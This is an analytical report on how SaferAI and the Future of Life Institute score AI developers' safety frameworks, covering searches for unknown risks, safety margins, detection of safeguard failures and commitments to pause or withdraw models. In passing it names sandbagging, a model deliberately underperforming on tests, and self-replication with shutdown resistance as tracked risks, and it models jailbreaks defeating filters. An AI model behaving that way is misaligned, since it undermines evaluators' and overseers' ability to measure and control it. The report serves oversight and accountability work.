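In the version that SaferAI scored, Meta promises to hold an exercise not only periodically but also when a model is found to make it possible to carry out one of Meta's threat scenarios from start to finish. One of these scenarios is a fully automated attack on a well-protected company network, from the first intrusion to the ransom demand or the theft of trade secrets.

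Suppose a model can carry out every step of this attack except moving from one machine to the next, which a moderately skilled criminal can do by hand. The company would suffer the same damage, but the model would not have met Meta's condition. Stelling and colleagues criticise the trigger because a model can contribute a great deal to a harm without being able to carry out the whole scenario.

The trigger also cannot catch unknown risks, because it refers to scenarios that Meta has already written down. Only the periodic exercises could catch a danger missing from Meta's list, and Meta has not committed to a schedule for them.

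Meta has since moved the trigger earlier. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose July 2026 evidence includes Meta's April 2026 framework, reports that Meta now holds an exercise if a model is "likely to substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. The model in the example would probably meet this condition. The trigger still depends on a listed scenario, but SaferAI's objection to the old wording no longer fully applies. The 63% may therefore understate Meta's current commitment.

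The new framework also adds loss of control to the risks Meta covers, and lists radiological and nuclear risks and physical autonomy as emerging areas. But other developers had already listed loss of control and nuclear risks, so these additions do not show that Meta's workshops discover new risks.

### OpenAI's dropped workstream

The 2023 beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included the kind of commitment that SaferAI now finds missing, a dedicated workstream for identifying and adding "new or nascent categories of risk". It described the existing categories as "almost certainly not exhaustive". OpenAI removed the workstream in Version 2, released in April 2025. Stelling and colleagues list this among the changes that lowered OpenAI's score, and note that OpenAI would have scored higher on risk identification if it had kept the workstream.

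Version 2 does have a place for new risks. OpenAI divides the risks it follows into Tracked Categories, which have thresholds and required safeguards, and Research Categories, which need more study. The Research Categories include sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on tests, and a model's ability to replicate itself and resist shutdown. OpenAI promises to review the latest findings on each Research Category periodically. That promise is useful for risks OpenAI has already named, but it does not commit the company to looking for others.

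A newly discovered risk would also have to meet five conditions to become a Tracked Category. It must be plausible, measurable and severe, older tools must be unable to cause it, and its harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. Meta's 2025 framework uses similar conditions but does not require the risk to be measurable.

That extra condition is awkward for unknown risks, because researchers have usually not had time to build a good test for a newly found danger. SaferAI's scorers suggest the condition may be too strict, since the lack of a test does not make a risk safe to dismiss. OpenAI can still study such a risk as a Research Category in the meantime, but without the thresholds that would require it to act.

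OpenAI may have continued the workstream without mentioning it in its framework. The change still matters because an employee or a regulator could have cited the commitment in the beta text when asking what the workstream had found, and Version 2 contains no such commitment.

### Changes since July 2025

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute published SaferAI's scores on individual criteria for five developers. Each cell in the table shows the July score, followed by the score in the December 2025 paper.

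| Developer | Risk identification as a whole | Search before release | Findings update risk models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 28%, then 26% | 0%, then 0% | 10%, then 0% |
| OpenAI | 27%, then 32% | 3%, then 0% | 10%, then 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 17%, then 22% | 0%, then 0% | 10%, then 0% |
| Meta | 33%, then 23% | 0%, then 0% | 10%, then 0% |
| xAI | 5%, then 22% | 0%, then 0% | 0%, then 0% |

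OpenAI's score almost certainly fell from 3% to 0% because SaferAI changed its criteria. OpenAI published version 2 of its framework in April 2025 and was still using it in July 2026, so both scores probably cover the same text. In July 2025, SaferAI divided the search before release into five small criteria, and OpenAI earned 10% on two of them, one for its own testers' expertise and one for the resources and access it gives outsiders. By December, SaferAI had merged the five into two, each of which begins with a commitment to look for unknown risks. OpenAI makes no such commitment, so its testers' expertise no longer earned any points.

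A change in scoring probably also explains most of the drops from 10% to 0% for updating risk models. Stelling and colleagues report that only xAI and Google DeepMind changed their frameworks during the assessment. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had the same drop with no known changes to their frameworks in that period. Google DeepMind published a new version in September 2025, so either cause could explain its drop, but the identical drop for four developers suggests stricter scoring.

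New text had more effect on the overall risk identification score in at least one case. xAI's score rose from 5% to 22%, mainly because its risk modelling score rose from 1% to 31%. Its August 2025 framework includes a step-by-step account of how someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, which SaferAI's scorers consider one of the most detailed any developer has published. This is an improvement, but it concerns a risk that almost every developer already lists, so readers who saw only the rise to 22% might wrongly conclude that xAI had become better at finding new risks.

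SaferAI intends to keep its method fixed so that readers can follow developers over time. For unknown risks, readers can safely compare scores only from the December 2025 criteria onwards. The earlier scores are not good evidence that any of the five developers strengthened or weakened its search for unknown risks between the two editions.

### What FLI's grading sheet adds

FLI's Risk Identification indicator covers how thoroughly a developer has addressed risks known from the literature, whether it uses open-ended red teaming to find new ones, and whether it uses a range of techniques, such as threat modelling, to understand how harm could happen. The indicator is part of the Safety Frameworks domain, which FLI grades only as a whole, so FLI gives no separate grade for the search for unknown risks.

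Anthropic received a B- in the Safety Frameworks domain in July 2026, even though FLI's evidence for that edition records that neither of Anthropic's two policies specifies a way to identify new kinds of risk before release. Reviewers could give that grade for other strengths, such as Anthropic's governance, so readers can't learn of this gap from the domain grade alone.

The grading sheet is much more informative. Its row on identifying unknown risks has a short entry for each developer that has published a framework. Anthropic's entry also lists literature reviews, expert consultation, internal safety research, monitoring of released models and investigation of serious incidents. These come from the Frontier Compliance Framework, which SaferAI did not score. Monitoring and incident investigations could plausibly reveal new risks after release, so Anthropic's 5% score for that stage probably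 understates what the company has now committed to in writing.

Google DeepMind commits to keep assessing whether severe risks may arise in other areas and to update its approach as appropriate. This is more than SaferAI found in the previous version of the company's framework, but the sheet records nothing about who will do the assessments, when or how. By SaferAI's standards, the commitment would probably count as a bare mention. According to its entry, Meta carries out threat modelling in advance to help determine whether models with new capabilities pose novel risks. SaferAI left out much the same promise when it scored Meta's pre-release search.

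xAI has no process specifically for unknown risks, according to the Future of Life Institute, though it emphasises building realistic test environments. Watching a model in a realistic setting could reveal behaviour that nobody expected, but only if the testers pay attention to more than the behaviour they came to measure. OpenAI's entry is the passage on bug bounties and red teaming for flaws in its own systems. SaferAI's scorers do not mention that passage in their reasons for OpenAI's 0%.

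The row is marked "Not applicable" for DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral because none of them has published a framework. These entries therefore don't show whether the four developers look for unknown risks.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further than most frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, Measure 2.1 requires developers that sign the Code to always treat four risks as systemic (large enough to affect society as a whole): chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also follow a structured process to identify other systemic risks, so copying the four named risks into a framework is not enough. They must consider what the model can do, how it tends to behave and what tools it has access to, as well as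 data from outside the model.

The Code also requires signatories to develop scenarios for each systemic risk they identify (Measure 2.2). They must use those scenarios and the data they collected earlier when they model how the risk could turn into harm (Measure 3.3). This second requirement resembles SaferAI's demand that new findings feed into risk models.

Measure 3.2 calls for open-ended testing to find "unexpected behaviours, capability boundaries, or emergent properties". Its stated purpose is to improve the developer's understanding of a systemic risk, so the testers start from a risk already on the list. They may be more likely to find new routes to a known harm than new kinds of harm. Still, an unexpected behaviour could easily point to a danger outside the area they were testing, and a careful developer would follow it up.

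A developer can accept all of these duties and still get a low score from SaferAI if its framework does not mention them. Readers can reasonably expect a developer that has signed the Code to look for unlisted risks, and can ask it to describe the process, but they cannot tell from the signature alone how thorough the search is.

### Is a promise to look worth anything?

One objection to these criteria is that a promise to look for unknown risks is easy to write and hard to check. An auditor can compare a test result with a threshold when the risk is listed, but a search for unknown risks that finds nothing may have been either thorough or superficial. A developer could therefore earn points for a commitment that doesn't change its practices.

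SaferAI's demand for stated resources and expertise partly answers this objection. An auditor with access to a developer's records could check whether ten specialists really spent six weeks with a model and had the promised qualifications. Such a commitment also costs money to keep, so it is less attractive as an empty gesture than a promise only to "remain alert to emerging risks", which costs nothing and can't be checked.

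However, these details measure effort, not success. Ten specialists with similar backgrounds could all miss the same danger. A developer also can't easily explain why six weeks is long enough to find something that nobody has described. At best, it can point to past experience, such as making fewer discoveries in the later weeks of each search.

A developer could provide stronger evidence than SaferAI asks for. It could publish what each search found, with dangerous details removed, and list the resulting changes to its framework. It could also test the searchers by giving them a model with a dangerous ability that its staff know about but have not disclosed. If the searchers missed it, the developer would have good reason to doubt that they could find dangers nobody knows about.

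Outside testers could make a search more credible if they are free to report what they find. In July 2025, SaferAI included this freedom in its criteria for the outside search. It now scores separately whether developers let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, and all twelve developers scored 0% on this in December 2025. No framework guarantees that the public would hear about an embarrassing new risk discovered by an outside team.

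The low scores also count against part of the objection. If developers saw this promise as an easy way to gain credit, more than three of the twelve would have written something that earned at least 10%. Some may hesitate to promise a search because California can fine large developers for violating their own frameworks, and they would struggle to prove that they had searched properly. Others may have concentrated on the risks they can already measure.

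A score of 0% is weak evidence that a developer never looks for unknown risks, but much better evidence that outsiders cannot hold the developer to doing so. The difference between 0% and 10% means almost nothing, because a developer can earn it with a single sentence about red teamers. A score of 50% would mean much more, because the developer would have to describe a structured search in enough detail for someone to check whether it took place.

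## Judge the scores for safety margins

Neither of the two main ratings has a separate score for safety margins. Stelling and colleagues mention margins in the checklists for only two of SaferAI's 65 criteria. Those two criteria together make up 4% of a developer's total. The best score on each in December 2025 was 50%, and no developer with that score had stated how large its margin was. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has 37 indicators, none of them for margins. Readers therefore have to judge margins from several related scores and the wording of the frameworks.

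### Where a developer can leave room

The developer in the earlier example left a margin on capabilities by setting its threshold at 20 simulated break-ins, when its analysis suggests the danger becomes unacceptable at 40. It can also leave a margin on safeguards by requiring a jailbreak success rate below 1%, when its analysis suggests 3% would be enough.

The margin on the capability side has to cover whatever the tests miss. Suppose attackers, who have more time than the testers, could get the model to complete 8 more break-ins, and better tools add 3 break-ins a month after release. If the developer retests every three months, a model that falls just short of the threshold of 20 could reach almost 37 (20 + 8 + 9) before the next test, which is still below 40. If it retests every six months, the same model could reach almost 46, so a threshold of 20 is too high for that schedule.

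### Allowing for what tests miss

SaferAI has a criterion for each part of this calculation. Criterion 3.2.1.1 covers elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out everything a model can do. For full marks, a developer has to justify its claim that its testers try at least as hard as likely attackers would. OpenAI scored 90% in December 2025. It promises to test a version of the model that almost never refuses, and to use the best available scaffolds (software that gives a model tools and helps it through long tasks). It also treats any single test result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". Anthropic and Microsoft scored 75%, and five developers scored 0%.

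Good elicitation narrows the gap between what testers and attackers can get a model to do, so the developer needs a smaller safety margin. However, even OpenAI does not state how much computing power its testers use for fine-tuning (further training for a particular task). Outsiders therefore can't estimate how much more a well-funded attacker could get the model to do.

Anthropic scored 100% on retest frequency (3.2.1.2) for promising to repeat its full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training scale, or after six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other methods. The period used to be three months. Doubling it gave unmeasured improvements twice as long to build up, which calls for a larger margin, but did not lower Anthropic's score.

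The third criterion, 3.2.1.3, deals most directly with margins. It covers post-training enhancements, which improve a model after its main training through fine-tuning, better tools or more computing time per answer. A developer has to document how it includes these enhancements in its tests "and/or" state the size of its margin for later enhancements. It should justify that size with forecasts based on the pace of past improvements. SaferAI also wants the margin to reflect the type of model, because users can often get better results from a reasoning model by giving it more computing time.

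Because of the "and/or", a developer can score without having a margin. Microsoft earned its 50% largely by promising to retest at least every six months. Anthropic also scored 50%, and its framework does include a margin, or "headroom", in case someone steals or fine-tunes a model in the months after testing and pushes it past a threshold. Anthropic does not say how much headroom it leaves, and it admits that estimating these effects is very difficult. Google DeepMind got 25% for referring to a "safety buffer" without giving its size. OpenAI also got 25%, for a general promise to take the uncertainty into account.

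Anthropic's most concrete margin is in another part of the framework, where one threshold is a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. To rule this out, Anthropic tests for an easier ability, completing a wide range of software tasks that take 2 to 8 hours. A model that fails this test presumably can't do the researcher's job. SaferAI's scorers point out that Anthropic does not explain why it chose 2 to 8 hours, so readers cannot tell how much margin the easier test leaves.

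### Justifying a pair of thresholds

Under Criterion 2.2.3, the developer has to explain, for each risk, why its safeguards will keep the remaining risk below its tolerance once a model crosses the capability threshold. The explanation should include a numerical confidence level and "a possible safety margin, to allow for error". In the cyberattack example, the developer might show that it is 95% confident that the yearly chance of a $500 million attack is below 0.5%. Since its tolerance is 1%, it would have a twofold margin.

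Google DeepMind scored highest on this criterion in December 2025, at 50%, even though the scorers found no numerical confidence level or safety margin in its framework. It earned the score by describing its safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is acceptably safe) in more detail than other developers. The company's reviewers may consider how much the safeguards reduce the risk, how widely the model will be available and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. These details help explain how Google DeepMind reaches decisions, but the 50% is not evidence of a safety margin.

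Anthropic scored only 10%, partly because its framework let it lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind has a similar provision, which lets it judge that a release adds little risk if another company's public model is equally capable and less well protected. SaferAI's checklist rules out such comparisons, so the gap between the two scores must come from other parts of the criterion.

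These provisions can let a developer use up its safety margin even when the danger has not changed. Suppose a rival releases a model on which 10% of jailbreaks succeed. The developer in the example could then defend a 5% rate as an improvement on what is already available, even though its own analysis allows no more than 3%.

A margin also needs a definite threshold to measure from. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example. The developer could have left a margin by acting at 1.5 times the 2020–2024 rate. Version 3.0, which SaferAI scored, refers only to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", so nobody can calculate how far below the threshold 1.5 times would be.

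### Numerical limits for safeguards

SaferAI scores whether developers set numerical key control indicators (KCIs) for their safeguards. Its examples for safeguards against misuse are a jailbreak success rate below 1% and a refusal rate above 99%. No developer's framework had such a limit in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI scored 10%, and the other ten developers scored 0%. Anthropic got credit for saying that its defences might need "a high overall recall rate", meaning they would catch a large share of harmful requests.

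Google DeepMind did better on security for model weights, with 50%. It ties its thresholds to security levels from RAND, a US research organisation. RAND defines each level by the attackers it should stop, such as a person with general security skills, several weeks and up to $10,000. A developer could add a safety margin by preparing for attackers with $50,000. SaferAI did not give a higher score because RAND says only that defences will "likely" succeed, without giving a probability.

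Anthropic scored 10% on the same criterion for an estimate that 5–10% of its employees would need to work on security or related tasks. The estimate measures effort, so it can't show how much stronger the defences are than they need to be.

The table gives the December 2025 scores on all six criteria.

| Developer | Thresholds justified (2.2.3) | Later gains (3.2.1.3) | Elicitation (3.2.1.1) | Retest frequency (3.2.1.2) | Numerical limit, misuse (2.2.2.2.2) | Numerical limit, security (2.2.2.1.2) |
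|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| OpenAI | 25% | 25% | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| G42 | 25% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 25% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 10% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
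| Magic | 10% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Averaging these columns would not produce a sensible margin score, because Naver and Meta would tie at 17% even though nearly all of Naver's points come from its retest schedule. It is better to start with the first two columns and the scorers' reasons for them, then use the other columns to judge how large a margin the developer needs.

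### Why a margin needs numbers

A safety margin can require a lot of evidence. Suppose a developer expects 1,000 serious attempts a year to misuse its model and will accept one success a year on average. It then needs evidence that its safeguards fail at most 0.1% of the time.

The developer runs 3,000 tests, and the safeguards stop every one. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of this result would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit. After 300 tests without a failure, the developer could rule out only rates above 1%, and a rate of 1% would mean ten successes a year.

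So far, the developer has shown only that it meets its limit, with no room for error. To show a fivefold margin, it needs evidence that the failure rate is no higher than 0.02%, which takes 15,000 tests without a failure. If each test took an expert one hour, that would be more than seven years of full-time work for one person. A single failure would raise the number of tests needed to support even the original 0.1% limit to about 4,750.

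Lowering the failure rate from 0.1% to 0.02% reduces the chance of at least one successful attempt in a year from 63% to 18%. This margin would also keep the developer within its limit if the number of attempts rose to 5,000 a year or if real attackers succeeded five times as often as the testers, but not if both happened at once.

These calculations assume that the tests are independent and represent real attacks. Real attackers break both assumptions because they learn from failed attempts and share methods that work, so one successful jailbreak can lead to hundreds more. Many tests may also be variations on the same trick. If the 3,000 tests used only 30 distinct methods, they might provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, which can rule out only failure rates above roughly 10%.

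Attackers also look for the safeguards' weakest point, including with methods invented after the tests ended, rather than choosing methods at random from the developer's test set. Running more of the same tests doesn't address this. A developer could measure how much time, skill and money it takes to break the safeguards, and then require more than it expects attackers to have. OpenAI's framework lists a version of this approach, measuring red teamers' success relative to their resources, among the assessments the company might use.

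The figures of 3,000 and 15,000 are therefore minimums under favourable conditions. They are still useful, because a developer that claims a fivefold margin after a few hundred successful tests can't have shown it by testing alone.

### A rubric that asks about margins directly

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) covers whether a framework contains adequate safety margins, which the two main ratings leave out. The rubric has seven criteria, each graded from A to F, and 21 indicators to help graders apply them. The criteria cover how effective a framework would be if the developer followed it, whether the developer is likely to follow it, and whether outsiders can check.

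Safety margins belong to the robustness criterion, which concerns how well a framework works when risks change or when tests or safeguards fail. Alaga and colleagues describe the same two kinds of margin as the example above. A developer can introduce safeguards before they are necessary, or use stronger ones than necessary.

Redundancy, one of three other indicators of robustness, means using several methods that can make up for one another's failures. For example, if a filter misses 5% of attacks and account monitoring misses 2%, the two together would miss only 0.1%, provided that they fail independently. But a prompt with a disguised purpose might get past both, so the developer should not count on that rate without testing them together.

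A developer might stress-test its framework by listing worst-case scenarios and checking whether the framework would protect against each, or by asking outsiders to challenge its assumptions. The last indicator is whether the developer keeps revising its framework as evidence changes. All of these can support a margin. For example, a stress test might reveal that two safeguards depend on the same software, so a margin that assumes they are independent is too small.

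Alaga and colleagues also warn that the drawbacks of robustness may outweigh the reduction in risk. A threshold of 5 break-ins in the earlier example would leave a very large margin, but it might keep a useful model off the market for little benefit. Graders should therefore judge whether a margin suits the size of the possible harm and the uncertainty of the tests, rather than automatically give larger margins better grades.

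The rubric grades whole criteria, so a framework with no safety margin could still score well on robustness because of its redundancy and stress tests. It also has no sample commitments to show graders what an adequate margin looks like. Its creators suggest applying it through surveys, audits, or Delphi studies, in which experts grade a framework, discuss their reasons, and then revise their grades. An audit would be best for judging margins because auditors could see confidential test results.

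Nobody appears to have published grades based on the rubric. Stelling and colleagues describe it as a proposal that had not been put into use, and they designed SaferAI's criteria partly to fill that gap. They expect frameworks that score highly with SaferAI to do well on the rubric too. That expectation is untested for safety margins because no framework has scored above 50% on either of SaferAI's relevant criteria.

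### What FLI's grading sheets record

FLI's closest indicator is Risk Analysis and Evaluation. It has no separate grade, so the useful evidence is in the grading sheets.

The July 2026 sheets include Measure 4.1 of the EU Code of Practice, which requires signatories to leave a safety margin that covers the failure of safeguards. This is tougher than requiring a margin for imprecise tests. With 1,000 misuse attempts a year, a filter that stopped working for one week would leave about 19 unfiltered. If most of them succeeded, the developer would far exceed its limit of one success a year, however well the filter worked in the other 51 weeks. To cover that failure, the developer would need a second safeguard or a way to restrict access quickly.

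The sheets also record Anthropic's reference to "appropriate safety margins". The phrase shows that the company accepts the need for margins, but "appropriate" could mean 10% or a factor of ten.

The sheets record Google DeepMind's alert thresholds. Under the version of its framework that SaferAI scored, the company runs early warning tests to see how close a model is to a critical capability level, its term for the point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. It sets each alert threshold to flag models that might reach that level before the next risk assessment. If AI progress speeds up and the safety buffer becomes too small, the company may test more often or adjust the threshold.

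This is a sound way to set a margin on the capability side, and it follows the same logic as the break-in calculation above. But Google DeepMind does not publish the size of the buffer, the rate of progress it assumes or a fixed testing schedule, so outsiders can't check whether the margin is large enough.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) recommends that Anthropic replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. It also urges OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make their thresholds measurable. If the companies did so, readers could calculate some safety margins themselves, even if FLI never added an indicator for them.

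### Should a margin without a size earn credit?

There are good reasons to give a developer some credit for naming a safety margin. Staff, auditors and regulators can then ask how large it is and how the developer chose it more easily than if the framework did not mention one. The right size may also be uncertain, and a developer that admits this could be more trustworthy than one that publishes a precise figure without evidence for it.

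A single figure can also mislead. In the framework SaferAI scored, Anthropic declined to set a pass mark for red teaming because the right level depends partly on how well it monitors use and how fast it responds to jailbreaks. This is reasonable, since a jailbreak that works for an hour does less harm than one that works for a month. But Anthropic could still have published a pass mark for each response time.

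The main objection to giving credit for a promise to leave an "appropriate" margin is that a developer can hardly break it. The developer could halve the margin before an important release without changing its framework, and outsiders could not tell. A vague margin is easiest to shrink when a developer is under pressure to release a model, which is also when a margin is most valuable.

A developer that names a safety margin deserves a little credit, around 10% on SaferAI's scale. One that explains how it calculates the margin deserves more, perhaps 25% or 50%, because an auditor could repeat the calculation. Higher scores should require the developer to give the margin's size, a reason for that size and a rule for what happens when the margin runs out. SaferAI's 25% for Google DeepMind's safety buffer is about right, since the company explains the buffer's purpose. The 50% for Anthropic's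 headroom looks generous as a score for margins alone, but the criterion also covers how Anthropic tests for later improvements.

Developers that consider exact figures too sensitive to publish could give them to an independent auditor, who would publicly confirm that the margin exists and has not shrunk. They could also publish a rule instead of a number. For example, a developer could promise to set each threshold low enough that a model improving twice as fast as any previous one would not reach the danger level before the next test. Outsiders could check this promise against later test results.

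## Judge the scores for safeguard failure and contingency plans

Of the twelve developers that SaferAI scored in December 2025, Anthropic arguably had the most complete written plan for a failed safeguard. It promised to withdraw any released model it could not adequately protect, and to pause training of models at least as capable. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The scores in the paper by Stelling and colleagues still reflect the old promise, and Anthropic's overall grade from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) barely changed. Readers who want to know what a developer would do if its safeguards failed therefore need the scores on individual criteria, the wording those scores are based on, and the date of the framework.

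Three of SaferAI's criteria are most relevant. Criterion 3.2.2 covers whether the developer would notice a safeguard failure, 2.2.4 whether it would stop, and 4.1.4 whether its staff would know what to do. Together they make up just under 10% of a developer's total score.

### A failure from start to finish

The developer in the earlier example expects 1,000 serious misuse attempts a year and will accept one success. If a new jailbreak spreads online and 5% of attempts start to succeed, there will be about one success a week.

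The developer tries 20 jailbreaks on its own filters every week. If each has a 5% chance of success, there is a 36% chance (0.95^20) that all 20 fail and the developer sees nothing wrong in the first week. It needs about three weeks to be 95% sure of seeing at least one success. If managers then spend a week arguing over who may restrict access, about four jailbreaks will have succeeded by the end of that week.

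With 100 tests a week, the developer would almost certainly notice in the first week. If an engineer on duty could restrict access immediately, about one attack would succeed. Both calculations assume that the testers use methods as good as the attackers'. If they don't, the developer has to rely on other signs, such as suspicious accounts or reports from outside researchers.

The table gives the December 2025 scores for each stage.

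| Developer | Notices the failure (3.2.2) | Stops (2.2.4) | Knows who acts (4.1.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 43% | 50% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 43% | 50% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| G42 | 21% | 25% | 50% |
| Meta | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Cohere | 13% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 10% | 25% | 75% |
| Naver | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 4% | 25% | 0% |
| Amazon | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| xAI | 0% | 50% | 50% |
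| Magic | 0% | 25% | 25% |

Row averages would be misleading because a plan can fail at any stage. NVIDIA averages 37%, close to OpenAI's 39%, but its good score for emergency drills matters much less if nobody notices the emergency. Anthropic is the only developer above 25% in all three columns.

### Would the developer notice?

Criterion 3.2.2 has three parts. The developer's own monitoring counts for 40%. For full marks, the developer has to commit to checking its safeguards continuously, explain how confident it is that it would detect a failure, and analyse in advance how the safeguards could fail. The other two parts, which count for 30% each, cover whether independent experts review the monitoring methods and whether outsiders repeat the tests or run their own.

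In the example, a failure analysis might list a new jailbreak, a software update that switches off the filter in one language, and a stolen password that exposes the model's weights. For each, the developer would write down the first sign it expects and how long that sign would take to appear. If nobody tests the filter in Portuguese, this exercise should reveal it.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind all scored 50% for their own monitoring. Meta's total is 20%, compared with 43% each for Anthropic and OpenAI, only because Meta scored zero for outside checks. So the totals are a poor guide to which of the four would notice a broken filter first.

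Anthropic earned its 50% partly by promising to "prespecify empirical evidence" that would show its safeguards were working. This helps because staff who decide beforehand what a normal result looks like will find it harder to explain away a bad one. But Anthropic said only that it would review the evidence "on a reasonable cadence", which could mean daily or quarterly. It also promised to show that it would find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough to prevent a meaningful increase in attackers' ability to cause catastrophe, according to the excerpts in METR's survey of frameworks.

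Google DeepMind's score of 50% looks too high. In version 2.0 of its framework, the company listed what it would watch after release, including misuse incidents, further tests of its safeguards and statistics from its own monitoring. Version 3.0, which SaferAI scored, refers only to "post-market monitoring". Google DeepMind also used to promise to update its safety cases, and now says it "may" do so if it considers this necessary. SaferAI lowered the score for these changes, but 25% would better fit a text that gives no method or schedule.

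Meta promises to use what it observes in released models to judge "the adequacy of our mitigations", and to update its framework accordingly. It gives no schedule for this either.

The scores for outside checks also need careful interpretation. Anthropic had the highest score for having outsiders repeat its tests, 50%, although it never promised that anyone would. It promised to publish key materials from its evaluations and to ask experts for input. OpenAI scored 25%, even though it mentions working with third parties to test its safeguards when it considers this necessary and good testers are available. OpenAI scored 50% for outside review of its methods, but its firm commitments there cover security and leave out its filters.

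Amazon scored 0% on the entire criterion. It tests its safeguards before release and has a procedure for fixing "reported AI safety incidents", including jailbreaks. However, it does not commit to checking after release that the safeguards still work, so it might learn of a new jailbreak only when somebody reports it.

Microsoft commits to monitoring for abuse and gives staff, customers and outsiders ways to report serious incidents. Monitoring for abuse is a safeguard, but SaferAI is scoring whether anyone checks that safeguards keep working. Still, a customer's report could reveal a failure, so the 4% score may understate Microsoft's chances of noticing one.

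### Would it stop?

To get full marks on criterion 2.2.4, a developer must commit to pausing development, deployment or both if it cannot show that its safeguards meet the required level. The pause must last until the safeguards meet that level. The developer must also describe how it would pause before the risk becomes unacceptable, and how it would withdraw a model already in use.

Four developers share the top score of 50%, but their commitments are very different. Under the policy that SaferAI scored, if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place immediately, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer (the executive in charge of the policy) could approve temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance. These might include blocking certain answers or switching users to a weaker model for one subject. If these measures were not enough, Anthropic would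 replace the model with one below the danger threshold. If it could not secure the weights, it would delete them. It would also pause training of any model with similar or greater abilities until its security was good enough.

SaferAI's scorers objected that Anthropic had not specified its temporary measures in advance, which left the two executives a lot of discretion. They also wanted an explicit level of risk at which development would stop. These criticisms are fair, but no other developer covered temporary measures, withdrawal and training in such detail.

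Meta promises to "stop development" if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and the company cannot reduce the risk. SaferAI praises Meta as the only developer with both a clear commitment to pause and a clear process for deciding when to do so. However, a model reaches the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" one of Meta's threat scenarios. If a rival's model could already automate the same attack, Meta could argue that its own model does not uniquely enable it.

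Meta has a second way to end a pause. According to METR's excerpts, Meta investigates whether anything else would prevent the catastrophe, even if a criminal carried out the whole threat scenario. If so, it adds new scenarios to its framework and reassesses the model, which may then fall below the critical threshold. This is reasonable when the other barriers are real, but Meta itself decides whether they are.

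OpenAI's instruction for its highest capability level is to "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls" that would be good enough. Read literally, this could let development resume once OpenAI had written the controls down. OpenAI probably doesn't intend this, since elsewhere it requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development. The model in the jailbreak example is already public, so a bigger weakness there is that OpenAI describes no process for withdrawing a model.

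xAI's 50% is the hardest to defend. xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". It could leave the system running without breaking this commitment. G42 and Microsoft scored only 25% with firmer wording. G42 says that development "must be paused" if security falls short, and that it must restrict deployment if its protections against misuse do. Microsoft says it "will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it can't sufficiently reduce. SaferAI calls Microsoft's trigger vague, but xAI's is no clearer. xAI does at least cover systems already in use, but 25% would be more consistent with SaferAI's rule that "may" earns less than "will".

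Google DeepMind got 10% because it makes no clear commitment to pause development. It does say it will release a model that has reached a critical capability level only after a governance body finds the safety case adequate. Amazon makes a similar promise not to deploy a model until it has adequate safeguards, and it scored 25%. The 15-point gap is therefore weak evidence that Amazon would be more willing to hold back a release. Neither promise would help much if a safeguard failed after release.

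### When withdrawal is impossible

Developers can switch off a model that runs on their own servers, but they can't recall weights that other people have downloaded. Mistral, which releases its weights, told Axios that businesses using its models can build in the safety controls they need. That may work for a careful business, but if criminals remove the safeguards from their own copy, Mistral can't take it back. Developers that publish weights need to do more before release because they have fewer contingency options afterwards.

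Governments can also force a withdrawal. The US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of the model's public release in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The department cited national security and used an export-control directive. A developer that has practised withdrawing a model would be better prepared for such an order too, since customers may need a replacement at short notice.

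### How many frameworks have conditions for halting

METR records which elements each framework contains but does not score how strong they are. In the December 2025 version of its survey, nine of the twelve frameworks included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development.

| Conditions found by METR | Developers |
|---|---|
| Halting both deployment and development | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
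| Halting deployment only | Naver, Amazon, xAI |
| Halting development only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Neither | Cohere |

These counts are a generous measure of how many developers have promised to stop. METR includes Google DeepMind in both, but the passages it quotes describe when the company will consider a risk acceptable, so readers have to infer that it would otherwise stop. Some of the conditions are also optional. Google DeepMind may accept security that matches what other developers apply to similar models, even if it falls short of the level Google DeepMind recommends.

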